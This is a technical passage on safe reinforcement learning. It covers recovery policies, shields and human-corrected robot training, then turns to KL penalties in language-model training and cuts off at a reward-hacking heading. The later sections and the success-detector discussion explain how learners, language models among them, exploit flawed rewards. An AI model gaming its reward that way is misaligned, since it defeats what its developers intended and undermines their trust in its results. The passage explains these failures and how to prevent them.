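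One version of the guard used a simple rule that predicted the height after the next action. It prevented every violation in training, but the finished learner was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule left some states with no permitted action, so the learner could not learn to avoid being blocked. A version that planned several steps ahead produced learners that were safe without the guard.

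### Switching when estimated risk is high

Recovery RL, an earlier method from Thananjeyan and colleagues, uses a simpler trigger. According to Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, a neural network first learns from recorded safety violations to estimate the risk of each action. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use the same kind of estimate:

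risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if a violation occurs now and 0 otherwise, so each violation raises the estimated risk of the steps that led to it. If γ_risk is 0.9 and a fall is certain in k steps, the risk is 0.9^k. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger the recovery policy 11 steps before the fall. A lower threshold gives more warning but interrupts the learner more often.

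Wagener and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold can be too cautious in states where the fallback policy doesn't help. Suppose a stumbling robot has a 60% chance of falling under the fallback policy and a 50% chance if the learner first takes its own action. With a 30% risk threshold, the robot would switch to the fallback policy, making a fall more likely. SAILR would leave the learner in control because the learner's action is safer. In a calm state where the fallback policy has a 0.1% risk, the same threshold would allow an action with a 20% risk, but SAILR would block it.

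When the recovery policy acts, Recovery RL still records the action the learner proposed, together with what happened next. This makes sense if the recovery policy will always be there, but as in the helicopter example, the learner may be dangerous without it.

### How switching biases the learner's updates

These recordings cause a further problem for methods that learn only from their own current behaviour, such as PPO. PPO follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters θ most increases the expected return J:

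∇J = E[Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) × return]

The standard policy-gradient update makes actions more likely if high returns followed them, and its formula assumes that the learner's policy π_θ chose those actions. Suppose a robot is toppling, the learner proposes a kick, and the recovery policy crouches instead and prevents the fall. If the data record the kick, the update credits the kick for the rescue. If they record the crouch as the learner's choice, the update pulls the learner towards the recovery policy, even if crouching is useless for walking.

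*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this bias for robots that switch to a recovery policy whenever they leave a *safe region*, defined by distance from the robot's normal upright posture. For Go1, a four-legged robot, the distance combines the error in height, in metres, with the sideways and forward tilt, in radians. If the body is 5 cm too low and tilts sideways by 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, the distance is √(0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.16. If the safe region has a radius of 0.15, the recovery policy takes over long before the robot falls, which in the experiment means a height below 22 cm or a tilt above 60 degrees. The radius grows during training to give the learner more freedom.

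The probability of a whole run is the product of four kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the learner's choices inside the region, the recovery policy's choices outside it and the robot's physical response to each action. Only the learner's choices depend on θ. When Daneshmand and colleagues take the logarithm and differentiate, the other factors disappear:

∇J_mixed = E[Σ_{t inside region} ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) × return]

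This is the *masked* policy gradient, which skips the recovery policy's actions but still includes their consequences in the return. If the robot loses its balance under the learner's control and the recovery policy then fails to prevent a fall, the fall lowers the return credited to the learner's earlier actions.

The usual correction for data from another policy is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each step by π_learner(a|s)/π_recovery(a|s). If the learner would take an action with probability 0.1 and the recovery policy took it with probability 0.4, the weight is 0.25. For continuous joint movements, the ratio uses probability densities. A deterministic recovery policy always chooses one movement in each state, so it has no density. The ratio is then undefined, and limiting large ratios doesn't fix this.

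A random recovery policy makes the ratio possible to calculate, but the ratio can still be unreliable because the recovery policy behaves very differently from the learner. Daneshmand and colleagues found that the importance-sampling gradient could vary by up to 13 orders of magnitude more than the masked one. Limiting the ratios kept training workable but reduced the reward by 40% on one of their robots.

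The masked gradient is correct only if the switch depends on the state alone. In SAILR and Recovery RL, the learner's proposed action can trigger the switch, so the probability of a takeover depends on θ and the masked gradient leaves out part of the true gradient. The same proof covers Jump-Start RL, in which a teacher begins each attempt and then hands control to the learner, provided the learner doesn't influence when that happens.

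Daneshmand and colleagues list SAILR among the methods that do not correct the bias. This seems wrong, because Wagener and colleagues end each recording at the takeover, so their learner never trains on the fallback policy's steps. The drawback is that SAILR discards everything that happens after a takeover.

The masked gradient improves the combined return of the learner and recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference between this return and the learner's return alone, but with γ = 0.99 the bound is useful only if the learner, acting alone, would spend less than 1% of its time outside the region. Nobody can observe that fraction while the recovery policy keeps taking control.

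### Falls in three simulated robots

SafeExplorer modifies PPO by adding the masked gradient, calculating the value of a recovery from how it ended, and training the learner to imitate recovery actions only when the recovery succeeded.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on a half-cheetah, a four-legged robot called Ant and a simulated Go1. They trained each method with ten random seeds, for 8 million steps on the half-cheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1. PPO's average number of falls was 255 times SafeExplorer's on the half-cheetah, 43 times on Ant and 21 times on Go1. SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's reward on all three.

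| Average falls in training | Half-cheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a guard | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO with Recovery RL's way of recording actions | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including falls while training the recovery policy | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are constrained methods that penalise falls and use no recovery policy. Both fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on the half-cheetah, and CPO also matched it on Ant. SafeExplorer fell far less often than both only on Go1, so the ratios against plain PPO exaggerate the safety benefit of a recovery policy. SafeExplorer still earned more reward than both constrained methods in every test.

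The second row also tests a modified version of Recovery RL. To compare ways of recording the data, Daneshmand and colleagues trained Recovery RL with PPO and replaced its risk estimate with their own safe region.

The masked gradient correction seems useful mainly in combination with the other two changes. Without them, it produced the lowest half-cheetah reward of any version tested. A version with the biased gradient earned competitive reward on the half-cheetah and Go1, but it fell 11 and 3.4 times as often, respectively, as the complete method.

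### When the recovery policy drops the robot

Ant had by far the weakest recovery policy. With SafeExplorer, 8.7% of its recoveries ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on the half-cheetah. Daneshmand and colleagues blame the reward used to train the policy, which penalised strong movements and so discouraged the forceful corrections Ant needed. They kept the policy because a recovery controller on a real robot will also be imperfect.

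On Ant, two of the guarded methods fell more often than PPO with no guard. PPO fell about 38,000 times, compared with 52,000 for the version with Recovery RL's recordings and 55,000 for a version that also penalised takeovers. The learners kept returning to dangerous states, where the recovery policy kept failing, and they never learned to avoid those states themselves.

SafeExplorer avoided this cycle and reached the chosen reward threshold with all ten seeds, while the five other methods in the main comparison never reached it. Most of this improvement came from imitating successful recoveries, since versions of SafeExplorer that didn't do this reached the threshold with at most two seeds. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off the recovery policy after training, the SafeExplorer learner fell 90 times on average, compared with 939 for PPO in the same evaluation.

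A separate check on one training run of each version suggests that with imitation, the learner needed help less often and needed it in states where the weak recovery policy was more likely to work. The learner left the safe region 16,366 times with imitation, compared with 35,150 times without it. The recovery policy saved the robot in 91.3% of cases with imitation and 70.4% without it, which works out to about 1,400 and 10,400 falls.

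Adding a recovery policy as a precaution can make training more dangerous if the policy is too poor. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, recovery policies below a minimum quality caused roughly three times as many falls as PPO without a guard, and the learner failed to learn the task. The evidence for this is much thinner than for Ant.

This can happen because a cautious trigger also fires when the robot would have stayed upright by itself. Suppose the robot leaves the safe region 1,000 times and would fall in 100 of those cases without help. A recovery policy that fails 8.7% of the time would lead to 87 falls, only 13 fewer than without help, and one that fails 30% of the time would lead to 300. SAILR's comparison with the fallback policy could avoid some of these bad handovers, but only if it estimates the fallback's danger accurately.

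Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing the recovery policy before training the learner. The tester starts the robot in states just outside the planned safe region, from which it would otherwise fall, and counts how often the policy prevents the fall. On Walker2D, this test predicted how well the recovery policy would work as a guard, but the policy's training score did not.

### Learning recovery from people

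Shithil and Liu train their recovery policy on human demonstrations. A person remotely steers a robot arm from near-failure states back to safer ones, and the policy learns from the recordings before the task learner starts. The recovery policy therefore doesn't have to experiment near failure, where a wrong movement could damage the robot. The demonstrations also cover states that are missing when a teacher records only smooth, successful runs.

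Training combines imitation of the person with a reward equal to the negative of the estimated risk. If one recorded movement leads to a risk of 0.2 and another to 0.6, the reward is higher for the first. Imitation keeps the recovery policy close to movements the person demonstrated.

SEVI's trigger also takes account of how well the data support the risk estimate. A robot that meets an unfamiliar object may receive a low risk estimate simply because the network has seen nothing similar. SEVI therefore switches to the recovery policy if either the estimated risk or this uncertainty exceeds its threshold:

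uncertainty = β/(ν·(α − 1))

The network outputs ν, α and β for each state and action. ν measures how much evidence supports the estimate, while α and β describe how variable the outcome is. With α = 3 and β = 2, the uncertainty is 1 if ν is 1 and 0.05 if ν is 20. SEVI needs one network and one calculation, which saves time on a moving robot compared with the ten networks the TS2C guard used to measure uncertainty.

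In two simulated tasks and a real task of inserting a USB plug, SEVI had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than an earlier recovery-based method. It also had the highest final success rate of the methods tested. But many unsafe events remained even in the best case, and Shithil and Liu say their method does not guarantee zero violations.

The recovery policy may also be unreliable when the risk network is uncertain. If the network has little data on an object, the person may never have demonstrated how to recover from touching it, so handing over control could make matters worse. A trigger that detects uncertainty therefore still needs a default action that is safe in unfamiliar situations, such as stopping, though stopping is not safe for every robot.

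SEVI's task learner stores the action the robot executed and uses a training method that can learn from another policy's actions. This avoids PPO's bias problem. But SEVI adds no penalty for blocked actions, so the learner may keep proposing them and depending on the guard.

### Guards that come with a proof

Learned risk estimates can miss dangers. Formal methods instead use mathematics to show that a controller will obey a precise safety rule. Malaniya and colleagues describe several such designs. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a certified one before the system becomes unsafe. A *shield* rejects or replaces actions that would break the rule, and a predictive safety filter uses a model of the system to find an action close to the proposed one that meets the constraints.

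A robot in a corridor shows how a shield works. The robot moves a whole number of cells per step and can change its speed by 1 before each move. At speed 3, it needs 3 free cells to stop, because braking moves it 2 cells, then 1, then 0. If it keeps that speed with 5 free cells before a wall, it moves 3 cells, has only 2 left, and can no longer avoid a crash. The shield therefore makes the robot brake while 5 cells are still free.

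To build the shield, engineers search the model for every state from which the robot can obey the rule forever. They start with a list of all states where the robot has not crashed, remove those from which no action reliably leads to a state on the list, and repeat until the list stops changing. The shield then allows only actions that keep the robot in a listed state. This method needs no examples of crashes, and if the model is right, the learner cannot get around the shield by finding an unusual way to crash.

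That condition is hard to meet outside simple systems. If the real corridor floor is wet and the robot needs 6 cells to stop, it hits the wall, even though the proof still holds for the dry corridor in the model. The rule also has to include everything that matters, because a shield whose model contains only walls does not protect a person from the robot.

CALF-Wrapper, which Malaniya and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts with a fallback controller that engineers have already proved will reach a goal and stay there, such as a slow but stable controller for a robot arm. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, is faster but has no such proof. At each step, the wrapper chooses between them using the trained policy's value estimate and an adjustable amount of randomness.

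The proof shows that the combined system keeps the fallback controller's ability to reach the goal and stay there. The wrapper needs no model of the robot while it operates, although proving something about the fallback controller usually requires one. Malaniya and colleagues report an observed goal-reaching rate of 100% in tests on four simulated control tasks.

But the theorem does not guarantee safety along the way. A robot arm could knock over a glass before reaching the right position and still satisfy the theorem. The wrapper also works only after training, so it cannot prevent accidents while the policy learns. Some shields protect the learner during training, but engineers then need a model of the system before the learner has explored it.

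### Who supplies the guard, and at what cost

Every method here requires someone to build part of the guard before the learner starts. SAILR needs a definition of failure, a fallback policy and an estimate of how dangerous that policy is. Recovery RL needs recorded violations, so someone has to let them happen or reproduce them. SEVI needs a person to demonstrate recoveries and a way to detect violations, such as limits on contact force. Shields need a model and a formal rule.

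In SafeExplorer, the designer chooses the safe region by hand, and this choice strongly affects the results. In a separate Go1 experiment with a much larger region, the recovery policy almost never acted, and falls dropped by a factor of only 1.6 instead of 21. Daneshmand and colleagues chose the sizes for their main tests by checking that takeovers became rarer during training, without a systematic search.

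The recovery policy also has to learn, and it can fall far more often in the process than the learner it later protects. Before the main training began, the recovery policies fell 168 times on the half-cheetah, 17,723 times on Ant and 5,469 times on Go1. If all these falls are counted against one learner, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrinks to a factor of 21.3 on the half-cheetah, 2 on Ant and 2.8 on Go1. If they are spread over 40 training runs that share the same recovery policy, the factors rise to 200, 29 and 18.

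Sharing a recovery policy makes sense when engineers train many policies for the same robot. It also lets them choose where the early falls happen, for example in simulation or in a rig that catches the robot. But training the recovery policy in real time would take about 69 hours for the simulated half-cheetah, 42 for Ant and 28 for Go1. With a real robot, somebody would also have to keep resetting it into off-balance positions, because the recovery policy learns from random starts near failure.

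## Robot manipulation with sparse reward and few demonstrations

A robot arm that assembles delicate parts can't be allowed to fail thousands of times, whether the failures come from the learner or from a recovery policy in training. Its reward is usually sparse, because a score for partial progress would be a proxy that the learner may exploit. A few demonstrations show the learner what success looks like, which shortens the search and leaves less time for accidents. However, researchers in this field measure search time far more carefully than accidents.

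### Why a blind search does harm

Suppose an assembly takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (1/2²⁰). At ten seconds per attempt, it would take about four months to get its first reward. If one attempt in 10,000 breaks a part, the learner would break about 100 parts in that time.

The problem also appears on real robots. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms to insert a computer memory module, fit a car dashboard and flip an object in a pan. Without demonstrations or human corrections, the success rate was zero on all three tasks.

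The search takes longer when the goal is farther away. From a position three two-way choices from the goal, one random attempt in eight succeeds. Demonstrations include positions this close to the goal, along with the reward that follows them.

### Three ways to use demonstrations

RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), which Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws half of every training batch from demonstrations and half from the learner's own attempts, which the system stores separately. In the memory-module task, the 20 demonstrations contained at most 2,000 steps, while the learner produced 32,000. A batch of 256 steps therefore contains 128 from demonstrations, whereas drawing at random from all the steps would give at most about 15.

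The reward in the demonstrations spreads backwards through the Q estimates, so the learner has a signal to follow long before it first succeeds by itself. RLPD does not penalize the learner for acting differently from the human demonstrator, so the learner can switch to a faster way to do the task when it finds one.

Jump-Start RL uses a guide policy, such as a clone of the demonstrations, in place of the recordings. In the 20-choice task, the guide makes the first 19 choices and the learner makes the last, so half the attempts succeed. Once the learner is reliable, the guide makes only the first 18 choices, then the first 17, and so on until the learner makes all 20. Each stage adds one unknown choice. If a single success is enough to learn it, the whole task takes about 40 attempts instead of a million.

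The guide can be mediocre. If it gets each choice right 90% of the time, it still reaches the last choice without an error in 13.5% of attempts, and the learner first succeeds after about 15 attempts. The learner eventually replaces all of the guide's choices, so it doesn't have to inherit the guide's errors. But the guide gives little protection in an assembly task. It moves the arm through free space, then hands over control just before the parts touch, which is when an inexperienced learner can do the most damage.

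Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL adds live human corrections to RLPD. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A person then watches the robot and can take over with a 3D mouse at any time. The system puts the person's steps in both the demonstration store and the learner's store, but puts the learner's steps only in the learner's store, so training uses the corrections more often. Unlike methods that learn from takeovers alone, HIL-SERL also gives the learner a reward for completing the task.

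Luo and colleagues advise the human operator to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Long takeovers that finish the task can make Q estimates too high, especially early in training. As with PVP, credit for a rescue can spread back to the mistake before it.

### What HIL-SERL achieved

Luo and colleagues tested each finished policy 100 times, and HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all twelve individual tasks. The table shows nine of these tasks. The imitation policies learned from demonstrations and, for most tasks, from human corrections.

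| Task | HIL-SERL training, hours | Success with imitation | Seconds per task, imitation | Seconds per task, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Mount the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
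| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | not given | not given |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7% across the twelve tasks. The comparison is fairly strict, because on ten tasks the imitation learner had as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of correction. Live corrections were impractical for the Jenga and pan tasks, so those imitation policies were trained by plain behavior cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. A perfect score in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

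HIL-SERL was also faster because discounting makes an earlier success worth more. Luo and colleagues used ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.97. Inserting the memory module in 4.8 seconds is therefore worth 0.97⁴⁸, or 0.23, at the start of the attempt. The imitation policy took 8.3 seconds, which is worth 0.08. Imitation training does not reward a policy for being faster than the person it copies.

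More demonstrations did not make up for the loss of live corrections. When Luo and colleagues removed the corrections and supplied 200 demonstrations, the success rate was 100% with the pan, 48% with the memory module and zero with the dashboard. The dashboard task requires two arms to keep adjusting to each other, and recordings of smooth runs contain few examples of recovering from a poor grip.

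### When the success detector is wrong

HIL-SERL needs to recognise success automatically. Before training, a person steers the robot through about ten attempts while the system records roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell success from failure in the camera images, then supplies a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Collecting the examples takes about five minutes, and the classifier is usually more than 95% accurate.

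Even that accuracy can produce mostly false rewards. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts 3% of failed attempts, and the learner succeeds once in 100 attempts. The detector then rewards about three failures for every real success. Checking every step increases the risk, because a failed attempt of 100 steps has 100 chances for an error.

The learner also repeats whatever earned a reward. If the memory module looks inserted when the gripper holds it at a certain angle in front of the slot, holding it there earns the same reward as inserting it and is easier. The sparse reward is then misspecified, and, as with the Blocker in Road Runner, accuracy on recorded examples is a poor guide to reliability during training.

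Luo and colleagues respond by collecting extra examples of false successes and missed successes for the classifier, and by using several cameras where one view is not enough. This can fix the errors that people notice. Liu et al., whose AutoSERL system automates takeovers, avoid using a classifier by having a person label successes. This protects better against this kind of exploitation, but training still needs human attention.

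A simulator can check success by exact measurement. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, trained a simulated arm to install windows. A window counts as installed if its centre is within 2 mm of the target, it moves at less than 1 cm a second, and the cosine of the angle between its face and the wall exceeds 0.95. The speed limit rejects a window that only passes through the right position. But a cosine of 0.95 allows a tilt of up to 18 degrees, so the check could accept a crooked window unless the frame prevented the tilt. None of the conditions limits force, so a window rammed into place also counts as a success.

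### Learning to leave a mediocre demonstrator behind

Even with an accurate detector, demonstrations can hold the learner back. Many methods keep pulling the learner towards the demonstrator by maximising:

expected reward − C × KL(learner ‖ demonstrator)

Suppose a fast route earns a reward of 1 and a slow route 0.8, and the demonstrator takes the slow one 90% of the time. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each of the demonstrator's probabilities by e^(reward/C), then rescales them to sum to 1. With C = 0.5, it takes the fast route only 14% of the time, and more training won't change that. With C = 0.05, it takes the fast route 86% of the time. But a small C at the start would leave the learner without guidance before it had found any reward.

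*Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents a method called HYPO that weakens the pull in two ways. It shrinks C during training, and it keeps the learner close to a guide policy that also changes. If the guide in the example came to take each route half the time, the learner would take the fast route 60% of the time even with C = 0.5.

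The guide starts by imitating the demonstrations and gradually shifts to imitating the learner. A *discriminator*, a classifier that tries to tell demonstrated actions from the learner's, gives each action a score d between 0 and 1, with high scores for actions that look demonstrated. The guide then copies actions from both sources with these weights:

weight of a demonstrated action = α − η/(d(1 − d))

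weight of a learner's action = 1/(1 − d)

α is a constant, and η is the assumed share of the learner's actions that are as good as demonstrated ones. The researchers raise η as training progresses. Take α = 6. Early on, with η = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a demonstrated action has a weight of 5.6. Later, with η = 0.5 and d = 0.9, its weight is only 0.4, while a learner's action with the same d has a weight of 10.

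Neither weight depends on reward, so the guide follows the learner when η has risen and the learner's actions resemble demonstrated ones, whether or not the learner's actions work better. If the learner settles on poor actions, the guide may copy them, and the penalty would then discourage the learner from abandoning them.

The theory is stronger for the early phase than for the later one. For the early phase, Yang and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's action beats the learner's by at least some margin in every state, and they show that staying close to the demonstrator then improves the learner. This assumption fails if the demonstrator is poor in even a few states. For the later phase, they prove only a lower bound on the change in the learner's performance. The bound is never above zero, so it cannot show that the learner will surpass the demonstrator.

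Yang and colleagues tested this in simulation on four walking and running robots that earned +1 only after moving forward a set distance. The demonstrations came from a partly trained policy. PPO without demonstrations learned nothing useful. GAIL, which rewards the learner for resembling the demonstrator, only reached the demonstrator's level. LOGO, which follows a fixed demonstrator less closely over time, did better. HYPO beat all of them by a wide margin on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert trained with a dense reward. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list them, so the exact margins are hard to state. HYPO also performed well in simulated football and drone flight.

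Luo and colleagues' robot results are more mixed. They gave 200 demonstrations each to RLPD, without live corrections, and to DAPG, which keeps pulling the learner's actions towards the demonstrations. RLPD's success rate averaged 49% over the memory, dashboard and pan tasks, while DAPG's averaged 33%, about the same as plain cloning. On the dashboard task, however, DAPG succeeded in 18% of attempts and RLPD in none. A pull towards a mediocre demonstrator may still help when the learner can't find any reward.

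### Three studies from 2026

Recent systems try to learn from fewer demonstrations, in less time or with fewer corrections. Liu et al. use a single demonstration and automated takeovers. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 demonstrations with live human corrections. Jin and colleagues also use live human corrections, but only in simulation.

| Study | Robot and tasks | Demonstrations | Training time | Success without help |
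|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu et al. | Real, six tasks | 1 | 8 to 45 minutes | 50 of 50 on each task |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Real, five tasks | 20 | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success | 91.7% to 100% at the end |
| Jin and colleagues | Simulated, two versions of window installation | 50 | 3 hours | 100 of 100 on both |

AutoSERL compares the gripper's position with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward as the attempt progresses. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, a motion planner brings it to within 5 mm of that point, unless the point is behind the gripper. If the gripper stalls near the target, the arm returns to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration in which the objects make contact. Once an attempt succeeds with fewer than ten takeovers, the system switches them off permanently.

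Switching off the takeovers matters for the same reason as HYPO's moving guide. When Liu et al. kept them on while the robot learned to open a drawer, success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell. The complete system could improve on its demonstration. In one test, the trained policy inserted a plug in 54 steps, while the demonstration took 99.

Without the replay routine, guidance made the robot do worse than no guidance at all, apparently because it led the robot into near-failure states and left it there. The complete AutoSERL system did far better than SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL that lacks live corrections. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, SERL succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts at inserting a USB plug and at most 6 of 50 on any other task. But Liu et al. kept the starting positions fixed in these comparisons. AutoSERL also beat SERL when they varied a plug's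 position by up to 3 cm, although in that test they left the takeovers on throughout training.

ReF-HIL limits the influence of demonstrations by region of the action space instead of by time. A network learns to score how closely each action resembles what people did in similar states, and the method draws a boundary, called the Human Action Fence, around the actions that score at least 90% as high as a reference action. Inside the fence, the learner can choose the action with the highest Q-value, with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, an action's estimated value falls with distance from the reference action. The fence affects learning but does not stop the arm from making a dangerous movement.

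Luo, Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of this freedom on the task of routing two cables in sequence. After about 70 minutes, the learner succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 45% for a version that also penalised departures from the reference action inside the fence. Each version had only one training run. On a separate task, fitting a gear, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the time the task took.

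The second part of ReF-HIL stops the learner from undervaluing successful human behaviour. A separate network estimates the value of the reference action from successful human experience, and training penalises the learner's estimate if it is lower. The person can also mark states from which the robot cannot recover, so both networks learn low values for them. Without this part, success at cable routing dropped from 95% to 46.7%.

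The results for HIL-SERL are a reason to treat all of these success rates with caution. In the ReF-HIL experiments, HIL-SERL succeeded in 16.7% of attempts at pushing a block into place and in none at inserting a plug or routing the cables. The original HIL-SERL paper had reported 100% on every task, and Liu et al. found that it reached 50 out of 50 on six tasks within 70 minutes. Shorter training, harder tasks and different hardware probably explain much of the difference, so a success rate after an hour of training reflects the setup as much as the method.

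Jin and colleagues had the learner choose ten movements at a time, which together last one second. When an installation lasts 600 steps, the final reward has to spread back through only 60 decisions. Choosing whole sequences also helps the learner commit to one way of freeing a jammed window, such as pivoting it left, instead of averaging left and right pivots.

The experiments used a window that started either on a rack or in a random position on the ground. With neither action sequences nor human corrections, the robot never succeeded. Sequences alone gave 87% success from the rack and 76% from the ground, and corrections alone gave 53% and 56%. With both, the robot succeeded every time, after 12 minutes of human control for the rack start and 15 for the ground start. HIL-SERL reached 92% from the rack with 20 minutes of human control, and 82% from the ground with 26. Each figure comes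 from a single training session, and the same operator gave all the demonstrations and corrections.

The corrections mattered most after the window had entered the frame. When the robot started from the ground and received no corrections, it got the window into the opening in 94% of attempts but seated it in only 81% of those. Some of the takeovers were meant to keep the window from jamming beyond recovery. A jam in the simulator ruins one attempt, but on a building site it could crack the glass.

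### Fast training without a count of the damage

HIL-SERL and the three newer studies report success rates, training times and how much of the training a person or an automated routine controlled. Their main results do not count collisions, excessive forces or broken parts. Fast training leaves less time for accidents, but it does not show how often they happen. The 32,000 steps of the memory-module run were at least 320 attempts. If one attempt in 100 bent a pin, the robot would have damaged about three boards in an hour and a half, and its success rate and training time could be the same as if it had damaged none.

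The number of takeovers is a poor substitute for a count of accidents, since people also take over when a robot is merely stuck. Luo and colleagues report that a computer started up after their robot had assembled it, which they take as a sign that training had not damaged the components. This indirect evidence is reassuring about the final state of those parts, but it doesn't show how often the arm pressed too hard.

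In tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL uses a controller that behaves like a spring between the gripper and its target position, and limits the distance between them. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 cm, for example, the spring can pull with at most 10 newtons, regardless of the learner's action. This limit applies from the first step and doesn't depend on the success detector or the person's reactions. It does not cover the Jenga and pan tasks, where the learner commands forces directly to accelerate the arm.

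Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events on a real robot inserting a USB plug, showing that such counts are feasible. In HIL-SERL, AutoSERL and ReF-HIL, the learner already receives contact force measurements from the robot, so the researchers could have logged every hard impact without adding a sensor.

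## Language models tied to an imitation of people

A KL penalty can guide a robot towards its demonstrator while rewards are still too rare to learn from. Developers of language models use the same penalty mainly to stop the learner from exploiting flaws in its reward. The penalty keeps the learner close to a base policy, which for a language model imitates people. How well this works depends on how that policy behaves in situations those people never faced.

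### Imitation first, then reward

A language model is a policy that writes text. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of mostly human writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Both stages are behaviour cloning, so neither needs a reward.

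Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and brings in an imperfect reward. For open-ended requests, the reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a neural network that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learner may exploit this network's errors if it maximises the score alone. Training therefore usually subtracts a KL penalty of strength β for departing from the base policy, which is often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. In practice, training estimates this penalty from each token the learner writes:

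β × [log π_learner(token) − log π_base(token)]

Suppose the base policy gives a token a probability of 1% and the learner gives it 50%. The log probabilities differ by log 50, or 3.9 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). With β = 0.1, writing this token reduces the learner's reward by 0.39 points. A token that has the same probability under both policies doesn't change the reward.

The best policy reweights the base policy's probabilities by e^(reward/β), as in the earlier choice between a fast and a slow route. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states this result for language models. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one bad answer a score of 1 and gives every other answer 0, and the base policy would write the bad answer once in a million attempts. The best policy writes it 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05. If the base policy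 gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, it stays at zero for any β. The protection therefore depends on how unlikely bad answers are under the base policy, as well as on the strength of the penalty.

### Which developers still use the penalty

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all cutting-edge language models as learners with a KL penalty for departing from a purely predictive base policy. Training reports from the next two years are more varied, largely because many developers now train on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer.

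DeepSeek kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject. Its researchers write in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. They trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average.

DeepSeek's researchers also corrected how GRPO estimates the KL penalty. The older estimate for each token is r − log r − 1, where r is the base policy's probability divided by the learner's. If the base policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.001, r is 500. When the learner writes that token, the older estimate pushes its log-probability up with a weight of 499, while the corrected estimate uses a weight of log 500, or about 6. The researchers found that the oversized weights added noise and could make training unstable. *A Comedy of Estimators*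 (2025) supports the change with tests on the model Qwen2.5-7B, in which unbiased versions of the penalty always outperformed the biased one. Some disappointing results with KL penalties may therefore come from a faulty estimate.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no explicit KL penalty (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026). According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, some developers omit this penalty so that the policy can change more, while others find that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

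*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the penalty weight β to zero and cites earlier findings that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, the learner has no false rewards to exploit. But a checker that looks only at the final answer can still reward a correct guess or a faulty proof.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty only because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the learner and the base policy. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for designing catalysts, kept it to prevent worse language, changes in format and answers that exploit the reward.

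Some KL penalties compare the learner with the recent version of itself that produced the training data, rather than with an imitation of people. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed under sparse reward without this kind of penalty. The penalty limits how fast the learner changes, but not how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

### Reward hacking despite the penalty

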